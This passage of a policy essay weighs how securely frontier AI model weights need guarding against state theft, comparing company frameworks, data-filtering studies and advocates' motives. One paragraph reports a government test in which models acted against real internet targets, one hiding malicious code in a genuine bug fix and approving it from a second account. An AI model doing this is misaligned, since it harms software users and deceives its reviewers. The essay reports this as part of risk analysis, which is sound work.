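Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for two dangers, novel weapons and automated research, but has declared the arrival of only the second. By its own recommendations for the industry, state-level security is therefore due now because of automated research, not biology.

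However, the announcement does not oblige Anthropic to reach SL4. The policy requires the company to submit a risk report on such models to outside review if it has removed important information from the public version. The company must also delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence either that no competitor will soon have a comparable model or that every competitor that will soon have one already has strong protections that Anthropic lacks. It would therefore not have to delay in an ordinary close race with less careful competitors.

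Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced on 30 November a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's policy allows it to pause even when it doesn't have to. A pause gives the company time to improve its defences but doesn't itself prevent theft.

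### The 2026 risk reports

Since version 3, Anthropic has published regular reports on how much catastrophic risk its models pose, given its safeguards. The table compares the ratings in the February and August editions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), as recounted on rud.is.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
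| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Misaligned AI systems | Very low but not negligible | Low |

The rating for known weapons rose because of the contractor gap. According to rud.is, the rating for automated research did not change in August, so Anthropic may have raised it between the two reports. In February, the company rated novel weapons the highest of the four risks and called the threat inherently uncertain. Its recommendations may put automated research first, but the company was less confident about safety from novel weapons.

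Anthropic has since become even less sure that its models fall below the novel-weapon threshold. In the February report, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, but it could not confidently rule out some help to a moderately resourced state programme. In the system card for Mythos 5, a much stronger model, Anthropic again concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

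A thief would have the model without its safeguards, so by Anthropic's own assessment, stealing Mythos 5 would significantly help the kind of team the novel-weapon threshold is about. The SL4 recommendation still doesn't apply, because the model could not fully replace a rare expert. This is the best support for the biological argument in any of the company's documents, and it suggests that the threshold comes too late for deciding when to protect a model against theft. However, Anthropic did not say whether the same team could get similar help from an open-weight model.

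The tests used to make these judgements may also be falling behind. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, found that the newest automated test for the novel-weapon threshold, in which a model has to design RNA sequences, dated from May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also relies on evaluations that people carry out, which take much longer to repeat for each new model.

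According to rud.is, the August report describes weight security designed to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, while state attackers with the best tools are out of scope. Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It lists ten notable controls but has redacted caveats to six without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell how well the ten would work even against criminals.

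In these two parts of the report, Anthropic rates biological risk as low but admits that a capable state could probably take the weights. These judgments are consistent only if the company thinks such a theft is unlikely to happen soon or unlikely to lead to a biological catastrophe. The earlier estimates of *q*, the chance that a theft leads to an extra catastrophe, support the second explanation.

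### The missing danger

Offensive cyber capability is the best-supported additional reason for protecting weights against states, but Anthropic's policy includes neither a threshold nor a security level for it. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks the company has to deal with it in practice.

The policy defines catastrophic risk as the most severe harm from AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A few more attacks on the scale of NotPetya would not qualify. That limit is fair for a policy about catastrophes, but it makes the policy a poor guide to whether SL5 is worth its cost, because the owner of a secure data centre should count $30 billion of prevented damage as a benefit even if the damage wouldn't be catastrophic.

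Hacking still shapes much of what Anthropic does, and according to rud.is it is the heaviest driver of change in the August report. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with the normal safeguards removed and internet access enabled. In ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change. Anthropic responded by raising its rating for misaligned AI systems, treating the incident as a sign that its models might misbehave rather than as a reason to worry about theft.

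Cyber capability also determines which customers get which product. Anthropic sells its most capable model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms are the same underlying model. The general public can use Fable, which has strong filters on hacking and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

This arrangement works well against dishonest customers but gives no protection if someone steals the weights, because the public and restricted products use the same ones. Every data centre that serves Fable to the public therefore holds a copy of the model that Anthropic considers too dangerous to offer without filters. If the company kept the most dangerous abilities in a separate set of weights, it could store that model in fewer places and protect it at a higher security level.

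### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could help attackers with limited or moderate resources cause severe harm with biological or similar weapons. The company accepts that a leak could be very damaging, but reasons that these attackers are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. This resembles Anthropic's argument about known weapons and has the same weakness, because the attackers could get the weights second-hand after someone else steals them.

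Google DeepMind does have a threshold for cyberattacks, and recommends SL2 for that too. It recommends more security for models that can do AI research, with SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of a research team. Its reason is that a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones and acquire other dangerous capabilities, which would leave society less time to adapt. Like Anthropic, the company presents its security levels partly as recommendations to the whole industry, since one developer's precautions achieve little if a competitor's equally capable model is easy to steal.

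OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires the same standard of security for any model that reaches its "High" threshold in one or more of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't tie that standard to a RAND level. The High threshold for biology is close to the known-weapon threshold. Each area also has a "Critical" threshold, which for biology includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI had not yet worked out what security a Critical model would need, and said it would halt further development of such a model until it had.

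The table compares the three companies. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic has a single threshold for both kinds of research model.

| Danger | Anthropic's recommendation to the industry | Anthropic's own plan | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 or better | SL2 | High standard |
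| Novel biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | ASL-3 or better | No separate level | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
| Offensive cyber capability | None given | None given | SL2 | High standard; halt at Critical |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Roughly SL4 | Security research and close monitoring | SL3 | High standard |
| AI that fully automates AI research | Roughly SL4 | Security research and close monitoring | SL4 | Halt until a Critical standard exists |

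The order of the dangers is more informative than the exact security levels, which may not last because companies revise these policies often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026). Google DeepMind demands the most security for automated research, and Anthropic asks for protection against the strongest attackers for the same danger. The risk that a model might help a beginner make a known weapon does not trigger state-level security at either company. OpenAI's policy neither supports nor contradicts this ranking, because it requires the same security for all three dangers at each threshold.

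### Do the levels reflect danger or cost?

A sceptic could object that these policies reflect the security companies can provide as much as the security each danger warrants. No company can currently provide SL5, so a company that called SL5 necessary would imply that its own models were unsafe to build. The objection seems especially strong against Anthropic's plan, because Anthropic promises ASL-3 or better for both kinds of biological weapon and already had roughly ASL-3 security.

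Cost cannot easily explain the ranking, though. Protecting a file against a state costs the same whatever danger the owner has in mind, so a company that considered only cost would apply the level it could afford to everything, rather than require SL2 for biology and SL4 for automated research.

A more sophisticated version of the objection is that a company can easily promise expensive security for an ability it doesn't expect to see for years. When Google DeepMind paired SL4 with full automation, no model was near that threshold, while several companies were already struggling to rule out that their models could help with known weapons. If this were the whole explanation, companies would raise or reinterpret their highest thresholds as their models approached those thresholds.

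The evidence on whether companies will abide by their thresholds is mixed. Anthropic said publicly in November 2026, just before a huge sale of its shares, that it had met its research threshold. But nine months earlier it had stopped promising to match its own recommendations, so the admission had much smaller consequences for the company than it would have had under the earlier policy. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release.

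Self-interest could also affect the ranking, regardless of what security costs. If a rival steals a model that does AI research, the owner loses its lead and much of its future income. If a terrorist group eventually uses a stolen model to start a pandemic, almost all of the harm falls on other people. A company therefore has a private reason to protect its research models that it lacks for biological risk, so its policy may understate how much security biological risk deserves.

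This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between SL2 and SL4. Google DeepMind says it chose SL2 based on who can steal the weights, which would be an equally good reason in a government's policy. The bias is a stronger reason to doubt the ranking of novel weapons. Anthropic already believes that an unprotected copy of its model would significantly help a well-resourced team, and it would bear very little of the harm if that team succeeded.

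## Does the reason chosen change what is protected, when and at whose expense?

A developer that worries only about biological weapons might not have to guard its weights against states. It could train a model with too little information about dangerous viruses to be worth stealing for weapons work. This approach works less well if the concern is that states will use the model for hacking, and it doesn't work if the concern is automated AI research or great-power rivalry.

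### Removing the knowledge instead of guarding it

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it processes an enormous amount of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer removes text related to biological threats before pretraining. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. A less strict version passed some of those documents to a small model that decided which ones were harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

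O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). On the harder of two tests of threat-related knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated subjects. The researchers then retrained the models on the missing material, as a thief would. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). That was more than ten times as much retraining as other models withstood after the researchers had tried to suppress their dangerous knowledge once training was over.

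This resistance seems less impressive when measured in dollars than in tokens. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power to undo it would cost less than $100. An attacker would also need some skill and suitable text, which could cost more than the computing power. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining cost its makers more than $200,000, including its tests.

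Later experiments have made filters more precise and somewhat harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They tested this on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only made it as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power.

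In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also worked with medical text, combining a filter with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the text they had removed. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much retraining to undo this as to undo the filter alone, but that was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of 20 books.

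Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on biological models, which work with proteins instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger models lost more of their ability to analyse viral proteins, while all the models stayed about as good with other proteins. Retraining the largest model to recover that ability cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data, so filtering doesn't remove the need to protect weights.

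Frontier models are much larger, and nobody has published a comparable test on one. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Suppose retraining the smaller model costs $50. If a model 400 times as large needed the same amount of text, undoing the filter would cost about $20,000. If the amount of text also had to grow 400-fold, it would cost about $8 million. The evidence on whether larger models need more text is mixed. Larger protein models needed more data, while Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed slightly less, unless filtering was combined with suppression. Either sum is small for a state that might spend up to $1 billion on the theft.

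Filtering is more useful against second-hand spread, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might lack the data or the skill to retrain them. It also reduces the stolen model's advantage over an open-weight model, since a group with good enough data to restore the missing knowledge could use the same data to retrain the open-weight model.

But the biological case for SL5 depends mostly on novel weapons, and filtering is weakest there. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about threats when given a passage that contained the answer. Other safeguards reduced this ability, but none held up when the model was both retrained and given relevant documents. A trained team could give a stolen model the relevant scientific papers and use the model's general reasoning to work on them. Filtering therefore mainly addresses the danger from beginners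 and known weapons, a danger that adds little to the case for SL5.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid some of this loss. Developers add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and steer what the model learns about that subject into it. They can then delete the virology module from the public version and keep it for trusted scientists. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering. However, Roland and colleagues tested only a small amount of retraining and expect a better-equipped attacker could recover part of the missing ability.

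A company using this method could serve most customers from ordinary data centres and keep the virology module in a single SL5 facility, which might cost far less than securing every site. However, the module would be easier to smuggle out than a full model. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, each module was about 6% the size of the main model. At that ratio, sending out the module for a one-terabyte model through a connection capped at 100 kilobytes a second would take about a week, compared with 116 days for the whole model.

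### Why filtering doesn't replace the other reasons

Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws heavily on ordinary programming. Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to avoid extending what free models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

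| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but they cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. As with Mythos Preview, much of the ability probably comes from general programming skill, which customers want.

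Filtering is even less suited to automated AI research. Such research requires programming, mathematics and experiment planning, which a model learns from much of its training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. More importantly, AI companies want their models to do research, and a company that used filtering to keep this ability from China would lose it too.

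The same is true of rivalry in general. A stolen model is valuable to a rival government for the same reasons it is valuable to its owner. Making the model worse would reduce the lead that the policy is meant to preserve, so a government concerned about rivalry needs security that keeps the model from other countries without making it less useful at home.

### Protecting research methods too

If the aim is to preserve a lead over China, protecting the weights is not enough, because a rival could also steal the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how to protect these methods, which include model designs, training techniques and ways of selecting data. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, improvements in such methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level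 of performance. At that rate, a rival that obtained a year's worth of secret improvements could match the leader's results with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

Stolen weights give a state one model that it can use immediately. A stolen training method is useless without chips and engineers, but a state that has both can use it to improve every model it builds afterwards. This makes methods especially valuable to China and of little use to a terrorist group, which isn't going to train a frontier model. But some methods cheaply improve a finished model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use these on models that are free to download.

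Methods are also harder to protect than weights. They are in program code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, and an important idea may take only a few sentences to explain. A cap on outgoing data does not stop an employee from describing it aloud. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, with the help of 20 experts, identified 44 ways to steal methods and set out five security levels that match the levels for weights. The main defence is to divide research into compartments so that few people know everything.

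At the fourth level, employees would have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and let the company review their publications. At the fifth, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or do protected work from home, and some staff might live on site. These rules would slow research considerably, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection would be costly but disagreed about whether it was worth it.

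If biology is the only concern, a company could reasonably protect its model weights at SL4 or SL5 and give its methods only ordinary commercial protection. If automated research and rivalry are also concerns, the methods are clearly underprotected.

The gap affects the bundled case because adding a reason can add costs as well as benefits. In the earlier example, SL5 cost 10 units and prevented harm worth 13, including 5 from automated research and rivalry. Suppose a rival could cause half of that 5 by stealing methods instead of weights. SL5 would then prevent harm worth 10.5, barely more than its cost. If protecting the methods cost another 6, the company would be spending 6 to prevent harm worth 2.5. It should then secure the weights and accept that some of its methods will leak.

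### Who pays, and who counts as a partner

A pandemic would harm people everywhere, so most of the benefit of preventing one would go to people outside the country that pays for the security. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and produce about a quarter of global economic output. If SL5 prevented biological harm worth $4 billion, the American share would be roughly $160 million by population or $1 billion by output. A US government that counted only harm to Americans would therefore spend too little.

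A policy based on biological risk could correct this by sharing the cost among countries, much as they do for disease surveillance. It could also charge developers, through a levy or legal liability, because they create the risk and would otherwise bear little of the harm. Either arrangement would give foreign governments a reasonable claim to check whether the security works.

If the purpose is to preserve an American lead, the United States receives most of the benefit and has a good reason to pay. The national responsibility that Feldman and colleagues call for fits this purpose better than it fits pandemic prevention. But the same security also protects the companies' future income, so their shareholders should pay part of the bill rather than leave it all to taxpayers. Other countries would have little reason to contribute unless they expected access to the models.

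The purpose also affects how the United States should treat a company like Moonshot. Moonshot voluntarily made its free model worse at hacking, which helps potential victims of hacking in every country. Constantin also reports that in July 2026 the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. An official concerned mainly about biological or criminal misuse would want to work with Moonshot on filtering and might even help it protect its unpublished models, while one concerned mainly about rivalry would see this as helping a competitor.

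If criminals stole the uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, they would have a better hacking tool than the one Moonshot released. Someone who wants to prevent misuse should want Moonshot to guard it well, but someone who wants to preserve an American advantage might welcome American intelligence stealing it. A policy based on both reasons has to choose between them, or at least allow cooperation on some subjects and refuse it on others.

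Cooperation on filtering could also strengthen the biological case for guarding American weights. If every developer of open models filtered out dangerous biology, and attackers couldn't easily restore it, open models might fall much further behind there. With a lead of about 17 months in biology, the higher of the earlier forecasts would justify spending $10 billion on SL5, under the same assumptions as before. The total danger would be lower, but theft would account for a larger share of it.

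### When protection starts and ends

When protection should start and when it can stop depend on the reason for it. The companies' thresholds cover some of the starting points, but the stopping conditions in the table are inferences from how each kind of harm would occur.

| Reason | When the protection needs to be ready | What would allow a company to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | When a closed model can replace rare weapons experts and no open model can | A trial in which trained teams do as well with an open model as with the closed one, or defences that would contain a new disease |
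| Cyber capability | When a closed model makes state hackers much more effective than free models do | Open models that match it on realistic attacks, once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find |
| Automated AI research | When a stolen model would greatly speed up a rival's research | Evidence that rivals have equally good research models, or an agreement on AI development that each side can check |
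| Great-power rivalry | When a country has a lead worth protecting | The loss of the lead, or a verified agreement that makes it less important |

Work on SL5 has to begin well before the point in the middle column. If it takes two to three years, a company that expects a model to cross the novel-weapon threshold in December 2028 has to start between December 2025 and December 2026.

A company that cares only about biology could still pay now for what takes longest to prepare and put off the remaining spending until it had better evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need the highest security levels to plan early for slow items such as buildings, staff vetting and secure supply chains. Suppose these items cost $1 billion, and having them ready would prevent $5 billion of expected harm if a dangerous model arrived on schedule. Buying them early is worthwhile if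 the chance of such a model is more than one in five.

The bundled case gives less reason to wait, because Mythos Preview is already a powerful hacking tool and Anthropic says it has met its research threshold. If the combined benefits exceed the cost, construction should start now, and companies need temporary measures until it is finished. For example, they could keep their most capable weights at fewer sites or delay training models they can't yet protect.

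In principle, the biological reason for protecting a closed model has the clearest end point. It no longer applies once an open model gives trained teams the same help. The company could then move the old weights to cheaper storage and reserve the SL5 facility for newer ones. At the current pace, open models might provide the same help within a year of each closed model's completion, although nobody has yet run the trial that would confirm this.

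Government tests could provide similar evidence about hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot released on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July, so governments can evidently test a major open model soon after its release. If they tested every such model against the best closed ones, a company would know when a stolen copy of its older model no longer offered an advantage.

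When rivalry is the reason for protecting weights, it is much harder to show with a test that protection is no longer needed. If the American lead grows, there is more to protect, and if it shrinks, officials may argue that the country must protect what remains. Only a change in relations between governments would clearly remove the reason. Legislators who fund security on this ground should therefore set a date for reviewing the funding.

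Under a bundled policy, the loss of one reason may not be enough to end the protection. After a company has built a secure data centre, it can't recover the construction cost, so it should keep running the centre as long as

the harm it still prevents each year > its yearly running cost,

where the running cost includes slower research. Suppose that running the centre costs $2 billion a year and prevents $1 billion of biological harm and $3 billion of other harm. If open models catch up in biology, the centre is still worth running. If biology had been the only reason for building it, the same finding would justify closing it or returning to weaker security.

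## Is biological risk put first because it persuades?

A policy based on one danger should end when that danger does. If its supporters really want it for other reasons, they will resist ending it, and the public will have paid for a policy whose real purpose nobody explained. Some critics of AI safety campaigners suspect them of citing biological weapons in public while wanting protection for other reasons.

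The suspicion that biological risk is put first because it persuades combines three claims. The first is that the argument from biological risk is easy to explain and most people accept it. The second is that campaigners stress it for that reason, and the third, which is the most damaging, is that they don't believe it. Evidence that an argument persuades people doesn't show why anyone uses it or whether they think it is true. A doctor may warn a smoker about lung cancer instead of heart disease because patients fear cancer more, and the warning is still sincere and correct.

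### Why biology is easy to agree on

Almost everyone has lived through a pandemic, and no government openly defends biological weapons. RAND points out that the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries including China and the United States signed in 2023, highlights the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. A Chinese diplomat can support keeping pathogens from terrorists but is unlikely to support preserving an American lead in AI. The risk from automated AI research is harder to explain because the harm is indirect.

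The biological argument has moved some lawmakers. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, who co-wrote RAND's study of weight security, told a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that people in Washington feel they "get one shot" before Congress loses interest. Anyone who believes that has a strong incentive to lead with the most frightening reason, though that doesn't prove any particular person did so.

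The biological threat that frightens people is usually a lone attacker with a chatbot. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources, so the danger depends on whom the tools help most. But the biological case for SL5 depends mainly on trained teams and novel weapons. An advocate may win support for SL5 by describing the lone attacker, even though the less familiar argument about teams and novel weapons has to justify it.

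### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism is *Propaganda or Science* (2023) by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who checked every source on biological risk in a GovAI paper that argued against publishing the weights of some highly capable models. That debate was about open models rather than theft, but both arguments depend on the claim that a model without safeguards would help someone make a weapon.

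1a3orn proposed that a model adds to the danger only if it provides something people can't easily get elsewhere, and only if lacking that thing is a real obstacle. If manufacturing accounted for 99.9% of the difficulty of making a weapon, a model that supplied knowledge could remove at most 0.1% of it.

By this standard, 1a3orn found no good evidence in any of the sources. The best were statements from Anthropic, based on data nobody outside the company could see. Several of the others traced back to a single experiment, in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and gave some general advice. The experiment had no comparison group looking for the same information with a search engine, and 1a3orn thought most of it was easy to find.

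A second experiment had the same flaw. People with some training in biology used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model to research how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They found several of the necessary steps, but not all. The researchers had compiled the full list from published sources, so the information was already available to an expert. Because the experiment had no group limited to the internet, nobody could tell what the model had added. The researchers replied that models make such information quicker to find and understand. 1a3orn imagined that search engines had first appeared in 2020, and said the same reasoning would have led people to condemn them.

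1a3orn then looked at who had funded the research. Most of the relevant work came from people or organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the student experiment's authors worked, and at least $5 million to GovAI. 1a3orn offered two explanations. The funder might have wanted to learn the truth and failed to notice that the experiments lacked control groups. Or it might have wanted, and got, research good enough for a footnote in a paper whose conclusion was decided in advance. 1a3orn accepted that the truth could lie in between, but doubted that the research was an effective search for the truth.

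Politico described the same funder's influence in Washington. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. It also set aside nearly $3 million for a fellowship that placed advisers in Senate offices and federal agencies. That April, Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous biosecurity researcher calls the network "an epic infiltration".

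Some of the same people worked on weight security. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, helped write the interim version of RAND's study in 2023, the year he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. The final version thanks Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, and says that gifts from unnamed RAND supporters paid for the work. These ties don't show that anyone changed a conclusion, but a reader who wanted independent advice on how well Anthropic should protect its models would want to know about them.

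In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the broader accusation that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge after leaving that post. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that many critics of the AI industry would partly agree, because frightening warnings also make a company's products seem powerful and valuable.

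Sacks was talking about AI warnings in general, not biology in particular. His accusation would fit a law requiring SL5 better than it fits most laws, because only the richest companies could pay billions of dollars for security, and a smaller competitor might have to stop building frontier models.

### What the replies establish

Readers of *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that GovAI's paper said in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. The paper recommended that developers assess each model and be willing to keep it closed. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that the paper used claims about the distant future to recommend policies for the present.

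The accusation about money is weaker. A researcher who had spent 18 months at an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded could recall only one project that the funder had suggested. Another reader noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher 1a3orn cited for the view that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making a weapon. A funder that wanted only one answer would be unlikely to do that. Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that many of the people it funded did not share its worries about catastrophe, and RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

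A SecureBio employee accepted that the papers did not show current models increasing the risk, but said the public evidence is thin partly because researchers may know of realistic routes to a weapon that would be dangerous to publish. This is a reasonable explanation, but such secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as the employee acknowledged. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret information should be especially open about everything else, say in advance what evidence would show that models don't add to the risk, and pay trusted opponents to work with them.

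Researchers have since run much of the missing comparison. Several of the trials described earlier found no clear uplift, including one that RAND published after receiving the Open Philanthropy grants. It is no longer fair to say, as 1a3orn did in 2023, that this research has no apparent process that might conclude that open models are safe. GovAI itself later published Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), on how to turn tests of a model's abilities into estimates of risk.

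But the later studies also support 1a3orn's complaint that campaigners had claimed too much in 2023. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. 1a3orn's essay was largely right about the evidence, but its account of the campaigners' motives is much less convincing.

As for regulatory capture, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supported California's SB 53 only after lawmakers exempted all but the largest AI companies. A company trying to drive out small rivals would not have waited for that exemption. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025), but his support is weak evidence because his firm has invested in the company.

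There is better evidence that some people who warn about biological risk are sincere. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that publishing models with dangerous biological skills would cause many deaths, yet he doesn't campaign to stop it. Someone who raised the danger only to oppose open models would have campaigned. Anthropic filtered its models' answers about biological weapons even though this added computing costs and blocked some legitimate questions. In May 2025, it aimed its new protections only at attackers who don't work for states, passing up an obvious chance to use biology to win support for security against states.

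### The reasons advocates give

Private motives are hard to test, so the table below covers the reasons stated publicly in nine calls for stronger protection from 2023 to 2026. The earliest comes from interviews that Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, and RAND author Sella Nevo gave to VentureBeat in late 2023. Clinton said Anthropic worried less about losing intellectual property than about a powerful technology reaching the wrong people. Nevo thought models could plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years, and the reporter gave biological weapons as the example.

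Among the others, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) criticised the American government for its light regulation while Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting AI companies. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), Lohn told a US government commission on China why that country's motives for theft were growing. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning in July 2026.

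The entries come from the passages that explain why the models need protection, so biology may appear elsewhere in some of these documents.

| Date | Source | Reason given first | Place of biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Clinton and Nevo, in VentureBeat | Keeping powerful technology from the wrong people | The one specific example of misuse |
| 2024 | RAND | Intellectual property, then national security | Named after cybersecurity |
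| 2024 | Situational Awareness | China and military power | Not mentioned there |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Part of the main reason |
| August 2025 | Arnold | Chinese espionage | Misuse in general comes later |
| 2025 | IFP | AI's importance to the economy and defence | Only in an account of companies' promises |
| April 2026 | Lohn | An advantage for China in cyber operations | Not mentioned there |
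| July 2026 | Former officials, in Defense One | Chinese espionage | Not mentioned there |
| November 2026 | Feldman and colleagues | National security | Not mentioned there |

Only Anthropic put biological weapons first, alongside chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, and it was explaining protection against criminals. None of the calls for protection against states led with biology. Even RAND's report didn't, although it came from a centre devoted to biological threats and emerging technologies.

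Biology is more prominent in proposals about AI safety as a whole. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, opens by warning that models could help someone develop biological weapons or launch devastating cyberattacks. It would create a common scale of hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. Because its rules would cover everything a developer does, including how it offers a model to the public, biology is a more natural reason to put first there than in an argument about foreign spies.

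The emphasis has moved only somewhat from biology towards China and cyber, since Situational Awareness was already leading with China in 2024. The change is clearest in work by RAND authors. Biological weapons were the example in Nevo's 2023 interview, while the later proposal for IFP begins with the economy, defence, software and cybersecurity. It recommends that the government build the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them all, so its case doesn't depend on any particular danger having already arrived.

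New evidence explains part of the change, and an advocate who moved cyber risk to the top of the list in April 2026 may simply have been responding to it. Lohn said that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that leading models were beginning to give users an advantage in cyber operations. He cited Mythos, which China could not just try for itself, and the companies' backlog of thousands of undisclosed software flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also describes models such as Mythos as valuable targets for foreign adversaries.

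The audience may also explain some of it. A government that dislikes talk of catastrophe may listen to an argument about Chinese spies, and a writer who wants secure data centres could choose that argument for the same reason others once chose biology. A convenient argument about China therefore deserves as much suspicion as one about pathogens. We can't tell from these nine documents how common this is, because they are nearly all American and weren't chosen at random, and a commission on China would be expected to hear arguments about China.

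### The one reason everyone could agree on

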